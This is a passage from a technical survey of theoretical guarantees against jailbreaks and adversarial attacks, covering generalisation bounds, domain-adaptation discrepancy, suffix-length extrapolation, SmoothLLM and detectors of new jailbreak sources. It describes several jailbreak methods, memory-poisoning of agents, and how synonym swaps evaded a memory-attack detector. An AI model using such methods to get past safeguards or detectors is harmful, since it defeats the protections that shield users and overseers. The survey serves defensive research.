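The second theorem is about jailbreaks after safety training, and it treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution of models. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes harmful responses less likely but not impossible. They also assume that an attacker can reword the query to move the model's response distribution a distance of up to ε towards harmful responses. The attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful responses reaches a chosen threshold. The probability that the attacker can find a successful prompt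 is then at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, n is the number of possible responses, and a is larger when more of those responses are harmful. γ measures how densely the models cluster in the region where the attacker cannot move them past the threshold.

If safety training works well, γ is large and the limit can fall below zero, which makes it vacuous. For a single deployed model, γ is infinite if the model lies in that region and zero if it doesn't. The theorem then reduces to the question of whether the attacker can move this model far enough. "Unavoidable" is therefore too strong, because the conclusion depends on how far an attacker can shift the responses, which the theorem takes as given. The framework also does not cover multi-turn conversations.

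### Bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed compression bounds for a model that generates answers. During training, a program checks each answer and rewards the model, for example when its code passes tests. The model's answers are random, so the same prompt can earn different rewards. Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating the random numbers used to pick each word as part of the data. The prompt and the random numbers together determine the answer, so the usual compression argument applies.

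The description still has to be short. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) estimate in a blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, that a penalty of about 10 percentage points with 500,000 prompts requires compressing the update to a few kilobytes. The simple formula above gives about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. The smallest standard LoRA adaptor for their model is more than 500 times larger than their estimate.

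Training such a small adaptor directly gave poor results, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adaptor with reinforcement learning. They then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded the tiny adaptor's numbers to five levels. The bound depends only on the final adaptor, not on the size of the first. Without the imitation step, the bounds were 15% worse on average.

They tested Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts for each. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the trained model's measured accuracy, and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training.

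These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, but the theorem applies to any reward with a fixed range. If the prompts were jailbreak attempts and the reward were 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, the theorem would give an upper limit on the share of attempts that succeed. This is the kind of bound that AISI asked about. With a penalty of 10 percentage points, a model that gave harmful responses to 2% of the jailbreak attempts in its training set would have an upper limit of about 12%. But developers would need a very large set of jailbreak prompts and a grader to decide which responses are harmful.

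### New attack families

The bounds for judges and for reinforcement learning assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Lamb and colleagues state that a change to the prompt distribution, the answering model, or that model's sampling settings or system prompt requires a new bound. The distribution may include jailbreaks, as Egida does, but the bound then covers only that mix of jailbreaks. A new attack family changes the prompt distribution, so the old bound no longer applies.

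A bound on the judge's overall error does not guarantee a useful bound for each attack family, even for families in the training data. If a family makes up a share w of the cases, an overall bound of R only bounds the error on that family by R/w. With ten equally common families and an overall bound of 36%, the judge could be wrong on every case from three of them.

Computing a new bound takes little work once the developer has labelled examples from the new distribution. The adaptor did not depend on those examples, so they can serve as an ordinary test set, and the new bound doesn't need to include the adaptor's description length. Zhu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where only a Hoeffding allowance remains. But the developer can't get examples of a new attack family until the attack exists.

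## Bounds on the step from known attacks to unseen ones

Two lines of work bound the attack-shift gap. One treats a new attack as a new source of inputs and draws on domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one source of data and used on another. The other treats a new attack as a larger threat model. Both kinds of bound contain a quantity that depends on the new attack, so a developer who hasn't seen that attack can't compute them without further assumptions.

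### Attacks as sources of data

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave the domain-adaptation version in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, while trying to fix a weakness in a faster form of adversarial training that makes each attacked image with one gradient step rather than many. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained this way misclassified 26.6% of images under the same one-step attack. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. Training had distorted the network's loss close to each image, so a single gradient step pointed in a poor direction. This weakened the one-step attack and made the network seem more robust than it was.

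An image altered to fool one network often fools others too. Ensemble adversarial training therefore also trains on images altered to fool other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these attacks, because they don't use its gradient.

Suppose there are k such attacks. Let Aᵢ be the distribution of images, with their correct labels, that attack i produces, and let A* be the distribution that a future attack will produce. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a class H satisfies

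| R(h, A*) − empirical R(h, A₁…Aₖ) | ≤ disc + 2 Rad(H) + O( √( ln(1/δ) / N ) )

R is the average loss, N is the number of training images, and Rad(H) is the Rademacher complexity of the class. The last two terms cover the sample gap and shrink with more data. The discrepancy, disc, covers the change of attack:

disc = (1/k) · Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[ h₁(x) = h₂(x) ] − P_A*[ h₁(x) = h₂(x) ] |

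Any two models in H agree on the labels of some fraction of the images from a known attack, and some fraction of those from the new attack. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair of models, averaged over the known attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this in terms of rankings. The discrepancy should be small if the models that best resist the known attacks also best resist the new one. However, a stable ranking does not guarantee a small discrepancy. If H contains a model that labels every attacked image correctly, another model's rate of disagreement with it equals that other model's error. With a single known attack, the discrepancy is therefore at least as large as the change in any model's error. For example, if a new attack raises one model's error from 10% to 40% and another's from 20% to 60%, their ranking stays the same, but the discrepancy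 is at least 40 percentage points.

The theorem as printed also lacks a condition on H. If H contains only one network, the discrepancy is zero, because a network always agrees with itself, and the other terms vanish as N grows. Yet that network could misclassify every image from the new attack even if it classifies every image from the known attacks correctly. The standard domain-adaptation bound, by Ben-David and colleagues, adds a term to avoid this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes that term as the error of the best classifier that the two sources can share. If H contains a perfect classifier, the extra term is zero and the simpler theorem holds for the 0-or-1 penalty.

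### How large the discrepancy is

Tramèr and colleagues' published error rates give a lower bound on the discrepancy for their own experiment. The table shows two networks with no adversarial training under the same one-step attack. Only the network that the attacker used to make the images differs.

| Network tested | Error on images made to fool Inception v3 | Error on images made to fool Inception v4 |
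|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v4 | 39.2% | 60.2% |

The ranking reverses because each network is weakest against attacks made for it. Inception v3's error differs by 25.8 points between the columns, so the discrepancy between the two attacks is at least that large in any class that can represent this network and the correct labels. The most robust network in the paper was trained on attacks made for Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2, then tested on attacks made for Inception v4, among others. Averaging the same calculation over both training attacks gives a discrepancy of at least 24.7 points. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the error would rise by less than 24.7 points, even though the method and the pixel limit stayed the same.

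For flexible classes, the discrepancy is likely to be much larger. Suppose H contains one network that labels every image "cat", and another that labels images from the known attack "cat" and images from the new one "dog". If the second network distinguishes the attacks correctly 95% of the time, the two networks agree on 95% of the images from the known attack and 5% of those from the new one, so the discrepancy is at least 90 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the same point about domain adaptation in general, that the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily distinguish the two sources.

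A text classifier could probably distinguish optimised-suffix jailbreaks from role-play jailbreaks almost perfectly. The discrepancy between the two families would then be close to 100 points, and the bound would be vacuous even for a filter that blocked both families completely.

A developer who has unlabelled examples of the new attack can use them to estimate the discrepancy, but running the model on them and counting the failures is simpler and more informative. Without examples, the developer has to assume that the discrepancy is small. The informal version of the theorem includes this assumption, since it covers a future attack only if that attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the known ones.

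Domain-adaptation bounds have also been loose for neural networks when there is no attacker. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) computed existing bounds for image classifiers and found them all vacuous. The terms for the sample gap caused much of the looseness. Combining the bounds with PAC-Bayes methods tightened them greatly, but better sampling terms cannot remove the discrepancy.

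### Attacks made for held-out networks

Tramèr and colleagues used experiments rather than the theorem to judge how well their method worked on ImageNet. They held out three networks and used five attack methods against each one and against all three combined, for 20 attacks. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 16 steps out of 256. They tested the attacked images on networks that had never trained on attacks made for those three. The table gives error rates for Inception ResNet v2.

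| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack made for the network itself | Most successful of the 20 held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Also attacks on other networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training cut the highest error from 34.5% to 27.0%, only 6.8 points above the error on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training would have looked better if each model had been judged by the one-step attack on itself.

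But this was a narrow test of unseen attacks. The most successful held-out attack used a one-step method closely related to the one used in training. Multi-step methods, which are stronger when the attacker has the network's own gradient, rarely transferred between networks. When the attacker had the gradient, ensemble training protected no better than ordinary adversarial training against attacks with several steps or a random first step.

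A competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference offered a wider range of attacks, because other teams wrote them. Each defence's score was its average accuracy over the images from all the submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' network came first of 70 in the opening round, with 95.3%. They then released it, and most of the final entries built on it. Another team won the final, also with 95.3%, but its defence's accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, made random changes to each image before passing it to the network that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

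The average error can be low despite such a failure if few of the attacks succeed. With an average error of 4.7%, attacks that succeed 88.2% of the time can account for at most about 5% of the images. An attacker who knew which attacks these were could use only those.

All of these attacks stayed within a limit on each pixel. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a small extension of that threat model on handwritten digits. They tested two classifiers that were robust to pixel changes, one of which rounds every pixel to black or white. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees caused less than 5% error on its own, but rotating them and then running the usual pixel attack reduced accuracy to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced it to below 50%.

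### Variation and the gap between threat models

Dai and colleagues bound this kind of gap, where the new threat model T permits everything in the old one, S, and more. They write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into a list of features and g turns the features into scores for each class. Their bound depends on the variation of h, which is the largest distance the attacker can create between the features of two permitted versions of the same input, averaged over inputs:

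V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The theorem assumes that g stretches distances by at most a factor σ, and that the loss changes by at most ρ times any change in the scores, so σ and ρ are Lipschitz constants. To prove the theorem for a given input x, let x₁ be the version in T(x) with the highest loss, and let x₂ be any version in S(x).

1. The highest loss in S(x) is at least the loss at x₂, so moving from S to T adds at most loss(f(x₁), y) − loss(f(x₂), y).
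2. That difference is at most ρ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖, which is at most ρσ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.
3. T(x) contains S(x), so both versions are in T(x), and the distance between their features is at most the maximum in the definition of V.

Averaging over inputs gives

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

Because S does not appear on the right-hand side, the bound is usually above zero even when T equals S and the gap is zero. Dai and colleagues therefore prove a tighter bound. For each version of x in T(x), the developer finds the version in S(x) with the closest features, and the largest of these distances replaces the maximum in V. This bound is zero when T equals S, and it is small if every version in T(x) changes the features in roughly the same way as some version in S(x). The developer still needs to know T to compute it.

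### Expansion functions

A developer can compute V(h, S) but not V(h, T). Dai and colleagues connect them with an expansion function s, an idea from work on domain generalisation, where a model has to work on sources of data that it never trained on. An expansion function never decreases, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor h in the class. If such a function exists, the attack-shift gap is at most ρσ · s(V(h, S)). A developer who knows s can then compute the bound from the old threat model alone. A developer who only knows that s exists can still reduce the bound by reducing V(h, S).

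Often no expansion function exists. If the developer trains without an attacker, S(x) contains only x, and V(h, S) is zero for every h. Since s(0) must be zero, V(h, T) would also have to be zero, but most feature extractors vary over T. The same problem arises whenever the class includes a model whose features are constant over S(x) but vary over T(x).

For example, suppose a jailbreak filter blocks every prompt that contains a word from a list. Appending a suffix leaves the original words in place, so the filter's output doesn't change and its variation over suffixes is zero. Rewriting the request as a story can remove the listed words, and the filter then allows the prompt. Therefore no expansion function from suffixes to stories can exist for a class that includes this filter.

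Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function does exist when the features are linear, h(x) = Wx + b, and the threat models limit the size of the change. They also need a limit B on the ratio between the most and the least that W can stretch an input. If the limit on each of n pixels rises from ε₁ to ε₂, they prove that

s(z) = √n · B · (ε₂/ε₁) · z

is a valid choice. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so doubling the pixel limit gives a factor of at least 111. The true factor is 2, at least if one ignores the edges of the pixel range. With linear features, doubling every permitted change doubles every distance between features, whatever W is. The extra factor of √n · B appears because the proof bounds the two variations separately and then divides one bound by the other.

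No corresponding proof exists for deep networks, so Dai and colleagues looked for an expansion function empirically. They trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of two source threat models, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that limits the Euclidean length of the change. They saved each network every ten epochs and at its best epoch, giving 315 networks per source. For each one, they measured the variation under the source and under larger threat models. In every case, a straight line through the origin with a fairly small slope lay above all 315 points.

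This evidence comes from networks of one design, trained in similar ways on one dataset, but an expansion function has to hold for every model in the class, including any the developer might train later. The measured variations also come from a gradient search, which can miss the largest distance, so a line above all the measured points may lie below some of the true values.

### What loss the bound predicts

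In an appendix, Dai and colleagues use the fitted lines to predict the loss under new threat models. Here h covers the whole network, so g is the identity and σ is 1. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its slope with respect to the scores never exceeds √2, so ρ is √2.

For a network trained against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, the loss under that attack was 0.93 and the variation was 4.90. The published prediction for 16 steps implies a fitted slope of about 1.72, since

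0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 ≈ 12.85

The measured loss was 2.44. The table compares the predictions with measurements for networks trained with and without a penalty on V(h, S). StAdv, the displacement attack, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

| Trained against | New threat model | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted loss, with penalty | Measured loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
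| 8 steps per pixel | 16 steps per pixel | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| 8 steps per pixel | Euclidean length 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| 8 steps per pixel | Displacement | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 8 steps per pixel | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | Euclidean length 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | Displacement | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

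None of these predictions gives a useful limit on the error rate. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. The lowest prediction, 1.16, gives a limit of 167%. This conversion is part of the problem. Even under the training attack, where the measured error was about 53%, the loss of 0.93 gives a limit of 134%. The theorem can't bound the error rate directly, because the 0-or-1 penalty for each image jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant.

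The predictions also fail to identify the most damaging attack. For both networks trained without the penalty, the highest predicted loss is under a pixel limit, but the highest measured loss is under displacement. When the new threat model is a Euclidean length of 1, the predictions with and without the penalty are both below the measured loss, so they are not valid upper limits. For the network with the penalty, the theorem requires the variation under the new threat model to be at least 2.3 times the variation under the old one, but the prediction implies a fitted slope of about 1.1. The fitted version is therefore an estimate and not a guarantee. Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds "may not be good predictors of unforeseen loss".

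### Variation as a training penalty

The bound did lead to a useful change in training. Dai and colleagues add λ · V(h, S) to the usual loss under attack, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They estimate V during training by running two gradient searches at once, which push the features of two permitted versions of each image as far apart as possible. This requires only the old threat model.

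The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of a ResNet-18 trained against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, with λ = 0.5. In each row for a new attack, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the training attack. The last row also includes an attack that changes the image's colours.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.83% | 72.91% |
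| 8 steps per pixel (training attack) | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| 12 steps per pixel | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| Euclidean length 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Displacement | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| All attacks combined | 2.48% | 12.59% |

The improvement under the combined attacks is probably not due to chance. Over three training runs, average accuracy under these attacks rose from 2.16% to 13.35%, with standard deviations below one point. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten points, and an attacker who can choose among these attacks still succeeds on 87% of images. A weaker penalty (λ = 0.3) had a smaller effect on both measures, giving 79.36% accuracy on unaltered images and 8.28% under the combined attacks. The penalty worked better for a network trained against a Euclidean limit, raising accuracy under the combined attacks from 0.33% to 11.77% while lowering accuracy on unaltered images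 by about three points.

Training on the attacks used in the test helps much more. A ResNet-18 trained on all of them reached 27.23% accuracy under their combination. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.81%, higher than with the penalty.

The penalty can also matter less when the training attack is better chosen. Dai and colleagues tried the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which limits the perceptual difference between the original and attacked images, as measured by another neural network. With a small limit, the penalty raised accuracy under a similar set of combined attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%. With the limit doubled, it raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

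These results show that the penalty works, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Reducing V(h, S) lowers the limit on the gap, but not necessarily the loss under attack. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores has no variation and no attack-shift gap, but it is useless as a classifier. In the 8-step experiment above, the penalty reduced the variation from 4.90 to 0.98 but raised the loss under the training attack from 0.93 to 1.26. The loss at 16 steps still fell because the gap shrank by more than this increase.

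### When neither threat model contains the other

The 2022 theorem requires T to contain S, which rarely describes two jailbreak families. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed that requirement. For a given network and any two attacks, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n images,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average of [ d₁(x) + d₂(x) ] + M₂ · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

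L₁ and L₂ are the losses under the two attacks. The distance dᵢ(x) is the furthest attack i can move the network's scores from their values on the unaltered image x. The loss has Lipschitz constant M₁ and largest possible value M₂. The last term is small, at about 1.4% of M₂ for 10,000 images and δ = 5%.

The distances are a bigger problem, because a developer needs the new attack to compute one of them, and because the bound adds the two distances even if the attacks are identical and the gap is zero. The theorem also requires a loss with both a Lipschitz constant and a maximum. Cross-entropy has no maximum. The 0-or-1 penalty has one, as Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues point out, but it has no Lipschitz constant. A loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the correct class's score rises above the others would meet both conditions.

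They also used the distance as a training penalty. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against attacks under a Euclidean limit correctly classified 2.08% of images under displacement. Adding the penalty raised this to 48.23% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points. When they later retrained the network on displacement alone, accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.84% to 62.22% with the penalty, and from 69.70% to 45.45% without it.

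Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues ran a wider test, with less encouraging results. They trained each network on one attack and tested it on 12, including artificial snow, JPEG distortions and a kaleidoscope pattern. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of the 12 works best on each image.

| Penalty during training | Trained against a Euclidean limit | Trained against a pixel limit |
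|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1.31% |
| Variation, as in the 2022 paper | 5.40% | 5.08% |
| Largest distance from the unaltered image | 5.94% | 5.52% |
| Average change under uniform random noise | 6.23% | 8.36% |
| Average change under Gaussian random noise | 4.18% | 6.28% |

Penalising the response to uniform noise did best in both columns, although it does not search for the largest distance in the theorem. The noise penalties may reduce that distance indirectly. But the benefit could come from making the network less sensitive in general, in which case the success of the variation penalty is weak evidence about the bound. Even the best network was wrong on more than 91% of images.

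### Domain generalisation and language-model attacks

Some researchers have treated unseen attacks as a problem in domain generalisation. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats each attack as a domain, even when two attacks differ only in their settings. This connects attacks to a larger body of theory, but risk on an unseen domain is hard to bound there too, which the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) attributes to "the absence of target data". Most of the results it describes apply only to particular kinds of model or need strong assumptions about how the domains are related.

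More recent bounds often address a change other than a new kind of attack. *TAROT* (2025) bounds the risk under attack when the images come from a new source but the kind of attack stays the same. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies domains chosen by an adversary and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how much data learning requires.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) bounds how much a detector's success rate can change when the attack changes. The detector protects a language-model agent with a long-term memory, where an attacker tries to plant an entry that the agent will later retrieve and act on. The detector flags entries that are unusually similar to users' queries. The bound depends on the Wasserstein distance between the detector's scores for the known attack's entries and its scores for the new attack's entries. This is the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one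 distribution into the other. Unlike the discrepancy, this distance is defined for one detector rather than every pair of models in a class, so it can stay small when the two attacks look different but get similar scores. However, estimating it still requires examples of the new attack.

Gowda's experiments also show that changing the attack can defeat such a detector. Combined defences caught every entry from three published attacks without false alarms. Replacing words with synonyms then let entries evade detection, and the agent still retrieved them almost as often. The detector's main guarantee covers continuous changes to the numbers that represent an entry, whereas swapping a word is a discrete change.

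### Detecting a new attack source

If no bound covers a new attack in advance, a developer can at least try to notice when one arrives. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of jailbreak prompts could have come from any known source, which they define as an attack method applied to a particular model. Their detector, Persist-3, works as follows:

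1. It takes the model's internal representation of each prompt and measures how far this lies from the typical representation for each known source.
2. It converts each distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far away. A low value is evidence against the source.
3. It averages the evidence against each source, −ln of the p-value, over the last ten prompts.
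4. It raises an alarm if the evidence against even the best-fitting source stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. They also added each detector to two existing jailbreak defences, so that an alarm sent all later prompts for stricter review. This caught another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

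The theorems give an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm and a lower bound on the chance of detection. The lower bound depends on how far the new source is from every known one. The theorems do not bound the attack success rate (ASR) before an alarm or for sources that go undetected. They also assume that successive prompts come independently from one source for a while, so they do not cover an attacker who mixes methods or needs only one prompt.

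The detector works best where the discrepancy bound is weakest, because a jailbreak family that looks very different from the known ones makes the discrepancy large but is also easier to detect. Detection then provides the examples that the bounds need. Persist-3's decision depends on the last 12 prompts. If those were independent draws from the new attack and none had succeeded, the exact 95% upper limit on the attack's ASR per attempt would be 22%.

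## Predicting stronger attacks from weaker ones of the same kind

Bounds on the attack-shift gap need information about the new attack. Sometimes the new attack is only a stronger version of a known one, and the developer can measure its strength, for example by suffix length. Researchers can then try to extrapolate theoretically from weak attacks to strong ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this for suffix jailbreaks in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, using a much simpler model than a real chatbot.

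### A simplified model of suffix attacks

The model is a linear transformer, a one-layer simplification of the networks behind language models. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each consisting of a list of d numbers, x, and an answer, y = w · x. The weights w differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples before it predicts the answer to a final question. The attacker adds M examples at the end of the prompt and can shift the x in each one by a distance of up to r. The loss is half the squared difference between the predicted and correct answers.

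Fu and colleagues worked out which model results from training against suffixes of length M_train. They then bounded its average loss under the worst suffixes of length M_test:

loss ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O( N² · M_test² / M_train⁴ )

Here O(...) means at most some fixed multiple of the quantity in brackets. The result assumes that both suffix lengths are at most a fixed multiple of N, and that r grows in proportion to √d. The last term comes from three steps:

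1. The attacker controls a share M_test/(N + M_test) of the examples, and the largest shift in the prediction is proportional to this share. The loss squares the shift, which gives a factor of at most M_test²/N².
2. Training against suffixes shrinks the model's weights, so that each example has less influence on the prediction. When r is large, the weights shrink roughly in proportion to N²/M_train².
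3. The loss depends on the square of the weights, which gives a factor of N⁴/M_train⁴. Multiplying this by the factor from the first step gives N² · M_test²/M_train⁴.

This term stays constant if M_train grows as the square root of M_test, so the developer needs training suffixes only twice as long to defend against suffixes four times as long.

The shrinkage also makes the model less accurate on unattacked prompts. Suppose each example has 20 independent numbers with variance 1, the prompt has 100 examples, and r is √20. Without adversarial training, the model's average prediction on an unattacked prompt is 83% of the correct value. After training against suffixes of length 20, it is 8%, because the model resists the attack mostly by making little use of the examples in its prompt.

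The theorem bounds squared error in a regression task, not attack success, and its constants are unspecified. An earlier version of the bound has explicit constants, but it includes a term equal to twice the total variance of the d numbers. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an average loss of half that variance, whatever the attacker did, so this earlier bound is always at least four times that model's loss.

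Developers can take at most a predicted ordering from the theorem, in which attacks succeed more often as √M_test/M_train rises. The theorem suggests this ordering but doesn't prove it, because an upper bound can rise while the true loss stays the same.

### Tests on language models

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained six versions of each model, each against GCG suffixes of a different length, from 5 to 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then attacked each version with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, which gives 48 pairs of lengths per model. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of ten responses was harmful.

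Under GCG, the correlation between the ASR and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 for all five models. Four other attacks also write suffixes but find them in different ways. AmpleGCG, for instance, uses a language model trained to generate them. The correlations for these attacks were less consistent, as the results for two of the models show:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
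| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| GCQ | 0.0 | 0.72 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the missing correlations for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN to the success of the training, which reduced the ASR of both attacks to nearly zero in most cases. This is reasonable, since rates that are all close to zero have little variation to predict. A low correlation can therefore be a sign that the defence worked.

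The explanation fits BEAST on Llama-3-8B less well. With training suffixes of 20 or 30 tokens, BEAST's ASR was between 4% and 21% and did not clearly rise as the attack suffixes got longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on one attack may not generalise well to others. Sampling error could also hide a modest trend, because each rate comes from only 100 requests.

Training Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on BEAST suffixes instead gave better results, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 under GCG, now the unseen attack. The relationship can therefore carry over to another suffix attack, but a developer can't assume that it will.

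The high correlations for GCG are also less precise evidence than they seem. The published p-values were calculated as if the 48 results for each model were independent, but those results come from six trained versions and the same 100 requests. The correlation also combines the effects of training length and attack length. The table separates these effects for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, and gives GCG's ASR for each attack suffix length.

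| Training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5-token suffixes | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 20-token suffixes | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Longer attacks were much more successful against models trained on 5-token suffixes, but attack length made no clear difference against models trained on 20-token suffixes, even at six times the training length.

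These figures fit the square root better than a ratio of lengths. If only M_test/M_train mattered, 120-token attacks on the model trained at 20 tokens should have succeeded at least as often as 20-token attacks on the model trained at 5, but their ASR was 7%, compared with 30%. The square-root ratio puts the 120-token attacks between the 5-token and 10-token attacks on the model trained at 5 tokens, which had ASRs of 11% and 19%, both closer to 7%. But Fu and colleagues report correlations only for the square-root ratio, so their results don't show that it predicts better than, for example, a cube root.

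The conclusion that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones is better supported than the exact formula. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token suffixes gave strong protection against GCG suffixes of up to 120 tokens, and it took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

### Attacks that use no suffix

Suffix length can't measure the strength of an attack that has no suffix. Fu and colleagues tested two such attacks, PAIR and DeepInception, on the models they had trained against GCG. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's responses. DeepInception uses nested fictional scenes.

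Training on 5-token suffixes reduced PAIR's ASR from 84% to 53% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 20% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on suffixes of 10 to 50 tokens made little further difference, with ASRs between 42% and 55% on Vicuna and between 17% and 26% on Qwen. DeepInception's ASR on Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% with 5-token suffixes, 15% with 10-token suffixes and zero with suffixes of 20 tokens or more. On Qwen, it fell from 89% to zero with 5-token suffixes.

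Suffix training therefore helped against both attacks, but the theorem predicts neither result. The contrast may be partly because DeepInception used a fixed, hand-written template, which a model could learn to refuse, while PAIR can change its wording after each refusal.

In a follow-up, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) analyse training that perturbs the numbers representing each token instead of searching for a text suffix. They measure the strength of the training attack by the size of these perturbations. In a similar linear model, they prove an upper bound on the loss under suffix attacks, and this bound falls as the training perturbations grow. It also applies to a regression error and has unspecified constants. Their experiments on language models used only one perturbation size, so they don't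 test this relationship.

The training itself worked well against attacks without a suffix. Across six models, PAIR's average ASR per attempt fell from 21–64% to 4–15% after training. (These rates are not comparable with Fu and colleagues' figures, which count a request as a successful attack if any of ten responses is harmful.) But some models became much less useful. Mistral-7B's win rate against an older reference model, judged on answer quality, fell from 91% to 16%.

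### The original SmoothLLM certificate

Another way to measure a jailbreak's strength is to count how many of its characters a defender must change to break it. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on the observation that optimised suffixes are fragile. Randomly replacing 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes reduced the ASR from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

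SmoothLLM makes n copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the language model. If more than half of the responses are harmful, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a harmless one. (The certificate assumes that the defence can tell the two apart.)

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change, and works whenever fewer do. For such a suffix, they can calculate α, the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a harmful response. The probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack is then

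P[blocked] = Σ (t = n/2 to n) C(n, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(n−t)

with n/2 rounded up if n is odd. This probability is over the defence's own random changes to one given prompt, whereas a PAC bound averages over a population of prompts. No test data enter the formula, but it requires a value for k. Robey and colleagues plotted the guarantee for k = 2, 5 and 8.

### Allowing some altered jailbreaks to succeed

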